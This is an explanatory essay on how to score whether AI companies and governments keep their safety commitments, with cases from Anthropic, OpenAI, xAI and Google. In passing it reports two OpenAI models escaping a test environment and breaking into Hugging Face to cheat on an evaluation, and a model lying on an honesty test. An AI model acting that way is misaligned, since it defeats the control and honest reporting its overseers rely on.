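# Measuring how reliably AI developers and governments keep their commitments

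## What is being measured, and who uses the result

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have publicly promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, publish safety plans and share what they learn about risks. Governments have also begun to make promises to one another about AI. Most of these promises carry no penalty for breaking them. Researchers, campaign groups and journalists now compare what a company or state said it would do with what it did, and report the result as a grade, a percentage or a dated list. This work is only a few years old for AI, but political scientists have done much the same with treaties, alliances and election pledges for far longer.

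A government deciding how to regulate very large training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models, may hear from a company that it will halt any run that turns out to be dangerous. The government must then decide whether to rely on that assurance or to pass a law and send inspectors. A rival state may also offer to halt its own dangerous runs, and the government cannot pass laws for a rival state. The chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has already given an assurance of this sort. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he thinks it possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

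Officials would want to know whether the company could recognise the danger in time, and whether it would still stop if that meant losing its lead to a competitor. They would also want a way to find out if it didn't stop. The company's promise to stop is weak evidence, because a company with no intention of stopping would make the same promise. Past conduct is easier to check than intentions, and a company that has given up money to keep its word seems more likely to do so again. Amodei makes this argument about his own company, saying that it has at many points sacrificed revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for its mission.

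His latest example shows how much such a record can establish. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the company put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve its security and the model's alignment (roughly, how well its behaviour matches what people intend). *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic ever saw the original November date. It accepts that the company moved something, since Anthropic's share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month and a false statement there carries legal risk. So an outsider can be fairly confident that a delay took place but much less confident about its length. Evaluators inside the company could check the dates, and Amodei writes that Anthropic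 has begun to let some in. Even then, the delay would be evidence about a promise other than Anthropic's commitment to stop in certain circumstances. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic has not yet faced those circumstances.

A *commitment* is a public statement by an actor that it will or will not do something, whether or not the law can enforce it. *Promise-keeping*, the trait scorers try to measure, is how regularly an actor does what it committed to do. A *breach* is conduct that contradicts a commitment still in force, and a *withdrawal* is openly weakening or cancelling a commitment before the event that would have tested it. A company withdraws if it deletes its halting clause when no dangerous training run is expected, but commits a breach if it leaves the clause in place and trains a dangerous model. Amodei's sentence about stopping is an *untested commitment*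 because its triggering condition has not occurred, so Anthropic has neither kept nor broken it.

Some changes of position fall outside these headings. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported that OpenAI lobbied against a Californian AI safety law in 2025 and asked the state to strengthen it a year later. This is a reversal, but lobbying against a bill does not commit a company to keep opposing it.

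### Trust, trustworthiness, promise-keeping and safety

People who discuss whether an AI company is "trustworthy" often mean four different things at once. Being trusted depends on other people's opinions, while being trustworthy is a disposition of the actor itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* makes the same distinction, treating trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property. Keeping promises is a kind of conduct, and being safe is an outcome, meaning that the harm did not happen or its probability stayed low.

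Any one of these can be present without another. A swindler with good manners and forged references is trusted without deserving it. Some passengers distrust aeroplanes even though flying is very safe. Two hostile states that inspect each other's missile sites may both comply fully with a treaty while neither trusts the other at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, past a certain point, the more one party monitors another, the less it can be said to trust it.

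The difference between good conduct and a good disposition is subtler. The Encyclopedia's example is a sexist employer who reliably treats the women on his staff reasonably well because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. They would not call him trustworthy if they knew his reason.

Safety can fail even while an actor is doing what it promised. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a secure testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, reportedly looking for information that would let them cheat on an internal evaluation. OpenAI had promised the White House three years earlier that it would do internal testing, and the harm came out of that testing, whether or not the escape also breached another commitment. A sincere developer could also leave the world in more danger if its presence at the front of the field makes everyone else go faster. Amodei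 concedes that being ahead has this effect, though he believes a leading company can also improve its rivals' safety practices. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks those practices are woefully inadequate even at their best, and so considers this a bad trade.

Promise-keeping is the only one of the four that outsiders can hope to measure directly. This measure leaves out motives, and philosophers disagree about whether trustworthiness depends on them. On what the Encyclopedia calls risk-assessment views, an actor is trustworthy if it is willing to do the thing, for whatever reason, so a good record is most of what one could ask for. Other philosophers require the right kind of motive, such as goodwill or moral integrity. In *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) grant that trust in people and institutions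 depends partly on motives, but the mechanisms they propose mostly leave motives out and are meant to let developers prove themselves through behaviour that others can verify.

For a regulator this is a practical problem, because a company's motive for keeping a commitment determines what it does when circumstances change. A company that tests its models because testing is inexpensive and reassures customers will have a spotless record until acting on a test result would mean losing its lead. A promise to halt a training run is meant for that situation. A record of keeping easy promises, however long, is therefore weak evidence that the company would halt, and a few promises it kept at a real sacrifice may be stronger evidence.

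### Kinds of commitment

The best-known pledges to a government date from July 2023, when the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) set out voluntary commitments under the three headings of its title. Seven companies signed at first, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft; eight more followed that September and Apple in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, list the eight undertakings:

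- to have insiders and outsiders attack the models in search of dangerous behaviour ("red-teaming")
- to share information about risks with other companies and governments
- to protect model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy
- to reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities
- to develop ways of marking AI-generated content
- to report publicly on what the models can and cannot do
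- to carry out research on risks to society
- to put AI to work on problems such as climate change and cancer detection

Anyone checking whether companies kept the commitments needs to know which models were covered. The July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. The September text covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best, so the threshold differed between companies. Wang and colleagues, who later scored all sixteen signatories, point out that nobody set up a mechanism to monitor what the companies did.

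President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a newer set of pledges, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes it as voluntary; Trump called it "morally binding". Each company is to run controls on its models, assign an internal team to check those controls, hire an external auditor and have a board committee read the results. The Accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The six companies could therefore each hire a different auditor with a different method, and all keep the promise without producing comparable results.

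In December the White House announced dates for the commitments. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and that they "will aim to" have the board committee meet by 31 January 2027. A company that hasn't hired an auditor by the deadline has broken its commitment, but one whose committee first meets in February may be able to argue that it kept its commitment, because it agreed only to aim for the January date.

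Companies also make commitments without government involvement. A *safety framework* is a company's published plan stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them. If a company has promised in any detail to halt a training run, the promise is usually in its safety framework, which the company can ordinarily rewrite when it likes.

Some laws narrow that freedom. California's SB 53, on which OpenAI changed its position, requires AI companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more to publish and follow a safety framework covering catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or a model's escape from human control. These companies generally have 15 days to report incidents that cause injury or damage, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European Union's AI Act places duties on the makers of the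 most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice offers a safety framework as one way to meet those duties.

Agreements between states are different because no court can compel a great power to comply, and each party has to judge the other's compliance for itself. On AI, there is little compliance to judge so far. For example, Amodei mentions an incident-reporting hotline between the United States and China, but the commitment to report remains untested until an incident happens that one side would rather hide.

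### Kinds of measure, and how they go wrong

Scorers usually begin by breaking a commitment into *indicators*, single questions such as "Does the company have a programme for detecting insider threats?" They answer each question for each actor and turn the answer into a number or grade. A *checklist* is a fixed list of indicators that scorers answer from documents by stated criteria. In an *expert panel*, a small named group grades the actors from a shared file of evidence. In an *expert survey*, many specialists rate the actors separately and a statistical model combines their answers. A *case record* is a dated list of individual commitments and what became of each. A *composite index* combines several indicators, each given a weight, into one number.

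A measure has *validity* if it captures what it is named after. Wang and colleagues gave a company credit only where its own publications showed that it had acted, although seven of the eight commitments included no promise to publish anything. A company that guards its model weights well but publishes nothing about how would get the same zero as one that leaves them exposed, so the low average of 17% on the weight security commitment may be due in large part to companies not disclosing what they do.

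*Noise* means differences in scores that come from the raters, rounding or chance rather than from the actors being scored. For example, two teachers might give the same essay 62 and 68. If two AI companies' scores are six points apart, a reader needs to know how much two raters' scores for the same company would differ.

*Misattribution* is crediting or blaming an actor for an outcome that someone or something else caused, such as praising a neighbour for a quiet week when the neighbour was abroad. It is hard to avoid when judging companies. thezvi considers Anthropic's record mixed, and adds that circumstances have sometimes forced the company to do the right or wrong thing in ways that are not obvious from outside. Wang and colleagues face a related difficulty, because public documents seldom show whether a signatory did something because of its pledge or would have done it anyway.

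A *reference class* is the set of past cases that someone judges similar enough to the next case to help predict it. A family that wants to know whether a builder will finish their house by June looks at the builder's earlier jobs. If those were all bathrooms, the family learns less from them about how long a house will take. The government with the training-run question has a harder problem. It might find a few delays and pauses on a company's record, and it would then have to decide whether a six-week pause that the company chose in calm conditions belongs in the same class as an open-ended halt with a competitor close behind.

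### Who uses the scores

Avin and colleagues expected better assessment of developers to inform users' choices, employees' actions, investment decisions, legal recourse and new systems of governance. Different users need different things from a score. A regulator with few inspectors can use a rough score to decide whom to visit first, and an error means a wasted visit. Legislators have to make a larger decision about whether voluntary promises are enough or the country needs a statute. The White House Accord leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law over time. Evidence that the signatories had ignored it would strengthen the case for a law, but a clean record in the first year would not show that they will keep complying once it becomes expensive.

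Investors may read a good score as a warning. Anthropic listed the training delay among the risk factors in its prospectus and warned that safety measures could slow it relative to competitors, Tech Trenches reports. The share price is a poor guide to what investors thought of the delay. The shares closed 15.9% higher when the delay became headline news, but an index provider was adding the stock to its global indexes that same day, which obliges index funds to buy.

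Employees and job candidates have some leverage. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few candidates have said so. thezvi cautions that candidates who want to seem a good fit may name whatever practice they think Anthropic likes to hear about, which would give the other companies a false picture of what matters to recruits.

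Rival developers and negotiating states need the most accurate scores, because their own promises often depend on someone else's. Tech Trenches describes an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down only if every rival did the same, and dismisses it as a promise the company would never have to keep. Such a conditional pledge could still work if each party had a sound estimate of whether the others would comply. Two states considering a joint halt to dangerous training runs need the same estimate. If one halts because a record overstates the other's reliability, and the other secretly continues, the first may not find out until the second has the more powerful system.

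## When a commitment counts as kept, broken or withdrawn

To score a commitment, a scorer needs it to specify an actor, an act, a condition under which the promise applies, a date, and a standard of evidence for whether the actor did it. Few published commitments supply all five. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0 of the company's safety framework, comes close. In it, Anthropic promises to publish a "Risk Report" on its models every three to six months, with no condition attached while the policy is in force. The first report came out with the policy in February 2026, which made the next one due by late August, and anyone could check the company's website for it. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, accepts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that nothing in the text requires the company to write good reports. A thin report published on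 time would therefore still count as keeping the promise.

Anthropic also publishes a list of safety goals, which it calls public goals rather than hard commitments, so missing a goal is not a breach. But the company has committed to telling the public whether it meets its goals, and failing to do so would be a breach.

Promises to pause are harder to score, mostly because they depend on a condition. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised to pause training if a new model was at least as capable as one that needed a stricter level of security, and that security was not yet in place. Anthropic itself measured how capable the model was, and its chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decided whether the safeguards were good enough. An outsider who saw no pause couldn't tell whether the condition had never been met or the company had failed to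 admit that it had. Karnofsky writes that he felt strong pressure inside the company to conclude that its models fell short of the dangerous thresholds, although he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. So before recording such a promise as untested, a scorer should have some evidence, beyond the company's silence, that the condition was not met.

### Seven outcomes

The table below gives a rule for each outcome. The example is an invented company that promises to publish its safety test results before releasing any model that scores above 50 on a named test of dangerous knowledge.

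| Outcome | Rule | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | The condition occurred and the actor did the whole act on time. | A model scores 60, and the company publishes all its results before release. |
| Kept late | The actor did the whole act after the date, while it could still serve its purpose. | The company publishes the results a week after release. |
| Kept in part | The actor did a separable part of the act and left out the rest. | The company publishes results from two of its three tests. |
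| Untested | The condition has not occurred, or the date has not arrived. | No model has scored above 50. |
| Withdrawn | The actor openly cancelled or weakened the commitment before the condition occurred. | The company drops the promise in May, and its first model to score above 50 arrives in July. |
| Broken | The condition occurred while the commitment was in force, and the actor did not do the act. | The company releases the model and publishes nothing. |
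| Disputed | The outcome depends on a reading of the words, or on a fact, that the evidence does not settle. | The model scores 49 when the company runs the test and 53 when an outsider does. |

Someone who promises not to do something breaks the promise by doing it. An action can also come too late to count as keeping a promise. If a company promises to pause before training a dangerous model but pauses only after training is finished, it has broken the promise, because the pause no longer protects anyone.

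The scorer should first establish which text was in force on the day in question, then whether the condition had occurred, and then what the actor did. The first step takes care because policies can change often. The changelog in a later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions between April and 8 July 2026. If a company deletes a promise without telling anyone, the scorer should treat the old text as still in force until the public could reasonably have noticed, because a withdrawal has to be open to count.

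Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an account from a watchdog group called the Midas Project, describes two cases that illustrate the rules. Elon Musk's company xAI published a full safety framework in August 2025, six months after its own deadline, so it kept that promise late. In the framework, xAI ruled out deploying any model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time on that test. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A scorer would have to check whether the August framework contains that exception. If it doesn't, xAI broke the commitment, regardless of the reason it gave afterwards.

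In the other case, Google had committed to run new safety evaluations whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6% on one reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for the earlier Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, a Google spokesperson first said that the older model's evaluations applied, then that Google had run additional ones. If the commitment was only to run evaluations, private ones would satisfy it, but nobody outside Google can confirm that Google ran them. Without an agreed standard of evidence, the case is disputed.

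### Withdrawing a pledge before its test

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) wrote that "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build more capable systems exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures. The May 2025 version applied this commitment to the upcoming security level, ASL-3: "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". In version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic separated its own plans from a set of more demanding recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

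Anthropic replaced the general promise with narrower ones about "highly capable" models, which for now means models able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. If Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development as needed to contain catastrophic risk, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. The company also kept its existing ASL-3 protections. A scorer would record the general pledge as withdrawn and add the narrower ones as new entries.

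Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), who graded nine companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached danger thresholds. Some of the four cited what competitors were doing. Weakened and voided pledges should be recorded separately, because a company can still break what remains of a weakened pledge.

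Many people regard Anthropic's change as a broken promise. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that this is the view of many outsiders who follow the company closely, and that some now think no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. The argument that withdrawing a promise before its test is as bad as breaking it can be set out like this:

1. A promise to pause matters at the moment when pausing is expensive. Until then, its use is that other people can plan around it.
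2. People did plan around Anthropic's promise, for instance by working for the company, defending it, or pressing less hard for laws.
3. When the expensive moment comes, the company will carry on training, whether it withdrew the promise a year earlier or breaks it on the day.
4. By then the company has enjoyed the benefits of the promise without paying for it.
5. If that were acceptable, any company could withdraw each promise shortly before it became expensive, and no promise would restrain anyone.
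6. So withdrawing a promise before its test is as bad as breaking it.

There is some evidence that people relied on the pledge and that Anthropic encouraged them to. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a 2023 submission to the British government, Anthropic called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of its policy and stressed that it was adopting the policy unilaterally. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's post recalls that in almost every conversation on the subject, Anthropic employees described the policy as an explicit commitment and told the commenter to hold the company to it. Others never believed the pledge. Gallagher cites a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI,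 say they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

Withdrawing a promise in advance does not have the same result as breaking it, because people who learn of the withdrawal can act on it. Employees can leave, legislators can write a law, and rivals can stop assuming that Anthropic will hold back. The notice helps more the longer they have. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable probability of crossing the next major thresholds within two years, which would be useful notice. A withdrawal the night before a crossing would be almost useless to everyone else, so a scorer should record the interval between a withdrawal and the event that would have tested the promise.

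Leaving withdrawn promises out of the score gives companies an incentive to withdraw the ones that are hard to keep. Suppose a company makes ten promises, keeps the six easy ones and withdraws the other four before breaking them. It would have a perfect record.

#### The policy announced that it could change

Anthropic's defenders can point out that from the start, the company reserved the right to revise its policy. In 2023 it said it would update the document periodically. By 2025, changes needed approval from its board, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body. A footnote also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protections. Karnofsky adds that revising the policy was never easy. He began pushing for this revision in February 2025, a year before it took effect.

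How far this excuses the company depends on which version people had relied on. According to Williams and Freund's history of the footnote, the original policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic also wrote in the original, when describing how it would classify its models, that danger from other companies' models would not make danger from its own acceptable. The second version extended the exception to cases where any developer was about to pass a threshold without protections. Someone who joined the company in 2023 knew that the details would change but had little reason to expect Anthropic to drop the pledge because of competition. By 2025, anyone who read the footnotes could see that it might.

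Karnofsky describes the old pledges as "implied unilateral commitments", which understates the 2023 text. Anthropic's policy included the sentence "We commit to pause training before a model's capability level outstrips the Containment Measures", although Anthropic described the requirement to pause as implicit when it announced the policy that year.

In 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy instead of using the escape clause. Using the clause would have obliged it to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and to invest significantly in pressing the US government to act. Karnofsky's explanation is that invoking the clause would have alarmed nobody, and other developers would have learned that they could drop such commitments as soon as they became inconvenient.

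#### Circumstances changed

When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it gave three reasons that together made the old policy unworkable. First, its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it lacked good evidence that the risk was high. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. A report by the research organisation RAND describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". Anthropic adds in the policy that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that the company could not make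 unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Karnofsky's account, which he says is his own and not Anthropic's, fits this defence less well. He writes that the poor prospects for regulation were not recent news, that the revision was mainly about correcting design flaws, and that he doesn't think unilateral commitments to pause were ever a good idea. Most people would forgive someone for dropping a promise because circumstances had changed, but it is harder to judge someone who drops a promise because they now think it was a mistake from the beginning. The second reason also makes the company's conduct harder to predict, because an outsider can watch for changed circumstances but can't easily foresee when a company will change its mind.

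#### Open revision is not deceit

Williams and Freund compare three things Anthropic could have done. It could have kept the pledge and paused, which the company thought would mean falling behind and losing its ability to do safety research. It could have kept the pledge and later used the escape clause, in which case it would have been tempted to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. Or it could drop the pledge and explain why. They disliked this change at first but came to prefer it to the alternatives, because they think honesty is better than keeping commitments nobody will follow.

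This seems right but incomplete. A company that leaves a promise in place while privately expecting to carry on regardless is deceiving everyone who relies on it. Withdrawing the promise ends any deception, but the company keeps what it gained in the meantime. Williams and Freund themselves fault Anthropic for giving the impression that the pledge was binding and not correcting it.

Withdrawal therefore deserves its own entry. It should always count against whoever made the commitment, but less than a breach if it comes early and openly. It also affects how much weight to put on the next promise. Amodei's assurance that Anthropic "would stop" came after version 3.0, later in 2026, and it supplies fewer of the five things a scorer needs than the pledge the company withdrew. It has an actor and an act, but it applies only if the company comes to believe AI cannot be built safely, which outsiders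 can't observe.

### Ambiguous wording: the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI described it in the accompanying safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, as the first launch it was treating as "High" capability in cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. As Fortune (2026) summarises the framework, OpenAI will not release a model rated High in any risk area until it has put safeguards in place.

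The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated its own safety framework. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework requires safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have implemented these safeguards before release. California's SB 53 had made such frameworks binding on large developers a month earlier, and it also forbids misleading statements about compliance, so the group was accusing OpenAI of breaking the law as well as its commitment.

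OpenAI had introduced some safeguards against people misusing the model. Its *Cyber Safety* describes training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and using automated monitors to send suspicious traffic to a less capable model. The argument, however, was about protection against misbehaviour by the model itself.

OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the Midas Project had misread it. In the company's view, the extra safeguards are necessary only when High cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It gave this interpretation in the safety report and said its tests had found no such autonomy in the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that Steven Adler and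 Zvi Mowshowitz came to the same conclusion.

The Midas Project made two further arguments, which hold even if the wording was unclear. First, it said, OpenAI could not prove that the model lacked long-range autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI admits that it has no definitive way to measure this ability and relies on substitute tests. Second, the group argued that if the wording needed clarifying, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

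How to record this case depends on which reading is right. If High cybersecurity capability was enough to require the extra safeguards, and they were missing, OpenAI broke its commitment. If long-range autonomy was also necessary and the model lacked it, the condition never occurred, so the commitment is untested and does not count as kept. If autonomy was necessary and the model had it, OpenAI broke the commitment even on its own reading.

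OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold but was treating it as High anyway. A company shouldn't be penalized for rating its model cautiously, but it should be held to the rating it announced. Otherwise it could escape the commitments that come with that rating by later arguing that the model was never really High.

The scorer still has to decide whose reading counts. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, where the text was unintentionally ambiguous, the company would follow the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer or chief executive and try to clarify the wording in the next update. That rule may work inside a company, but if scorers adopted it, no company could break an unclear promise, and companies would have a reason to write unclear ones. A fairer method is to give the earlier text to several readers with no stake in the outcome and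 ask what it required, without telling them what the company did. The scorer uses their reading if they agree and marks the entry as disputed if they don't. A clarification that a company publishes along with a model comes too late to apply to that release, but it can apply to the next one.

The attorney general can enforce SB 53, and a finding from that office would carry more weight than a scorer's opinion. In February 2026 a representative told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Gallagher's account, written no earlier than late March, mentions no ruling or penalty and notes that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model ships. The entry for GPT-5.3-Codex should therefore be "disputed". A scorer should not treat the lack of a prosecution as a finding of compliance, because nobody outside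 the office knows whether it investigated.

The difference between withdrawal and breach also matters under the law. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, describes SB 53 as setting a very low floor, since a company may choose its own plan and change it as needed, as long as it does not violate the plan or lie about it. If OpenAI had openly rewritten the clause a week before the release, critics could at worst have recorded a withdrawal, not a breach.

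### Actors that promise nothing

An actor that makes no commitments can't break any, so it does well on a count of broken commitments. The Future of Life Institute lists three Chinese companies, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, as having no published safety framework. Each would have zero broken framework commitments, fewer than xAI if xAI breached its honesty limit as alleged. The institute's reviewers, who do not simply count breaches, gave xAI a higher grade for safety frameworks (D) than DeepSeek (F).

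Turning the count into a rate helps less than one might expect. The simplest rate divides the number of commitments kept by the number kept plus the number broken. Take three imaginary companies:

| | Kept | Broken | Breach count | Rate of keeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 18 | 2 | 2 | 18/20 = 90% |
| Company B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2/2 = 100% |
| Company C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0/0, undefined |

Company A has the most breaches, although it has kept nine times as many promises as Company B. B still has the higher rate, based on only two promises. Company C has no rate because it made no promises. The accurate entry for C is "no record", since 100% would treat making no promises as keeping them all, and 0% would treat it as breaking them all. An actor whose commitments are all untested also gets "no record", which creates a separate statistical problem.

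One remedy is to print the number of tested commitments beside every rate, so that readers can see how few B's 100% is based on. Another is to score the breadth of an actor's commitments separately from how well it keeps them. The scorer uses a fixed list of topics on which any developer of powerful AI might make commitments, such as testing before release or pausing at a stated threshold, and records how many of them each actor's current commitments cover. With ten topics on the list, Company C would get "0 of 10; no record", and B might get "2 of 10; kept 2 of 2".

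A breadth score also accounts for withdrawals. When a company drops its promise to pause, its breadth falls from that day, even though its rate of keeping promises stays the same. If each promise covers one matter, the company that withdrew the four of its ten promises that were hard to keep would go from ten matters covered to six, so readers would see the withdrawals despite its perfect rate.

However, a breadth score depends on someone's judgement of what developers ought to promise, and not every developer accepts the usual list. Mistral, a French company that publishes its models' weights, received the lowest overall score in the institute's index. It told Axios that the index penalises open developers, whose customers can build in the safety controls they need (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). A scorer could mark some matters as not applicable to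 such a company, but only under a published rule, because otherwise every company would ask for exemptions.

Laws can force companies to make commitments but are less effective at making those commitments demanding. Because SB 53 makes a framework binding, a company takes a risk by putting anything demanding in it. Gallagher reports that just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it, so the law does not cover the company's more detailed scaling policy. The compliance document defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, and Gallagher thinks an auditor would probably find that Anthropic complies with it. A scorer measuring breadth should therefore give credit only where the text names an action the company will take and the condition that triggers it.

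## Misuse of power as a separate thing to measure

Scorers need a separate measure of misuse of power that doesn't depend on what the actor promised. A company that never promised to leave its critics alone can silence them with lawsuits without breaking a promise, and a president can deliver a promised tax cut and jail the opposition in the same week. Scoring the breadth of an actor's commitments helps only a little, because it shows which promises are missing but not what the actor did in their absence.

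### A definition and two hard cases

An actor *misuses power* when it uses its power over other people for an unauthorised purpose, or against the people it should serve. It has power over people if it can change what happens to them in ways they can't easily refuse or avoid. The scorer then assesses how far the actor escapes correction, that is, whether anyone can find out what it did, stop it and undo the damage. A single act can count as misuse even if it is corrected, as when a minister takes a bribe and a court convicts her a month later. But escape from correction determines how much worse things can get, and using power to disable a court or an auditor is usually a misuse in itself.

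The authorised purpose of a state's power comes from its constitution and laws. For a company, it comes from law, contracts and its own charter, and in OpenAI's case also from an agreement with two state attorneys general. People disagree about whom an AI company should serve, so the scorer has to state an answer before grading anyone.

Suppose a company supplies the only model that a region's hospitals can use to read scans, and it triples the price. The company has power over the hospitals, but charging for a product is an ordinary purpose of a business. The price rise is therefore not misuse under the definition, though a competition authority might object to it. If the company then offers the old price to any hospital that publicly opposes an AI safety bill, that is misuse, because the company is using the hospitals' dependence for something unrelated to the sale.

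Suppose that after an earthquake a president uses emergency powers to have the army distribute food, and also postpones the parliamentary session that would review those powers. Distributing food is what the powers are for, but postponing the session is a misuse even if every family gets fed, unless parliament had nowhere safe to meet. A scorer should therefore record the two acts separately and not let the food distribution excuse the postponement.

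### What the existing measures ask about states

Political scientists and campaign groups have rated governments for decades. V-Dem, the World Bank and Freedom House produce the ratings that come closest to measuring misuse of power. V-Dem is a research project at the University of Gothenburg that combines specialists' ratings with a statistical model, and Freedom House is an American advocacy organisation.

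| Measure | What it asks | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| V-Dem, legislative constraints on the executive | If the executive did something illegal or unethical, how likely is it that the legislature would investigate and report against it? Would an ombudsman or prosecutor do so? | Escape from correction |
| V-Dem, judicial constraints on the executive | Does the executive respect the constitution? How often does it comply with rulings it disagrees with? How often do judges simply follow its wishes? | Escape from correction |
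| World Bank, Worldwide Governance Indicators | The Bank combines other organisations' ratings into six scores, including the rule of law and how far people use public power for private gain. | Mostly use outside the authorised purpose |
| Freedom House, *Freedom in the World* | 25 questions, each scored from 0 to 4, such as whether the courts are independent and whether people can speak without fear of surveillance or retribution. | Both, in part |

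None of these measures includes a question about AI, such as whether the legislature can inspect the models that the army and police use, or whether a government could use AI systems to carry out an order its own staff had refused. Some misuse of AI would still affect the scores, since a government that used AI to watch its opponents would probably do worse on Freedom House's question about surveillance. But a country could keep a high score for years while replacing soldiers who might refuse an illegal order with machines that would carry it out.

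A country's yearly score also cannot settle whether its government misused its power in a particular case. Anyone judging that needs the documents from the case.

### Evidence about companies

No project rates companies in this way, so scorers must combine several kinds of evidence. Most of it concerns escape from correction, because employees and critics are often the only people able to say that something has gone wrong. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report. In 2025, during its litigation with Elon Musk, OpenAI served subpoenas on several nonprofit critics, including Encode and the Midas Project. The company said it wanted to know whether Musk was backing these groups. Litigants are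 entitled to seek evidence, so the subpoenas count as misuse only if they went well beyond what OpenAI needed for the lawsuit.

Lobbying is harder to interpret because a company can sincerely favour regulation and still oppose a badly drafted bill. Its opposition is stronger evidence of insincerity if the bill contains the same rule the company says it wants. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI and Google DeepMind align their policy positions with their stated safety commitments.

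According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military use and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Whether a reversal leads to misuse depends on what the armed forces then do with the models, which the company may not know.

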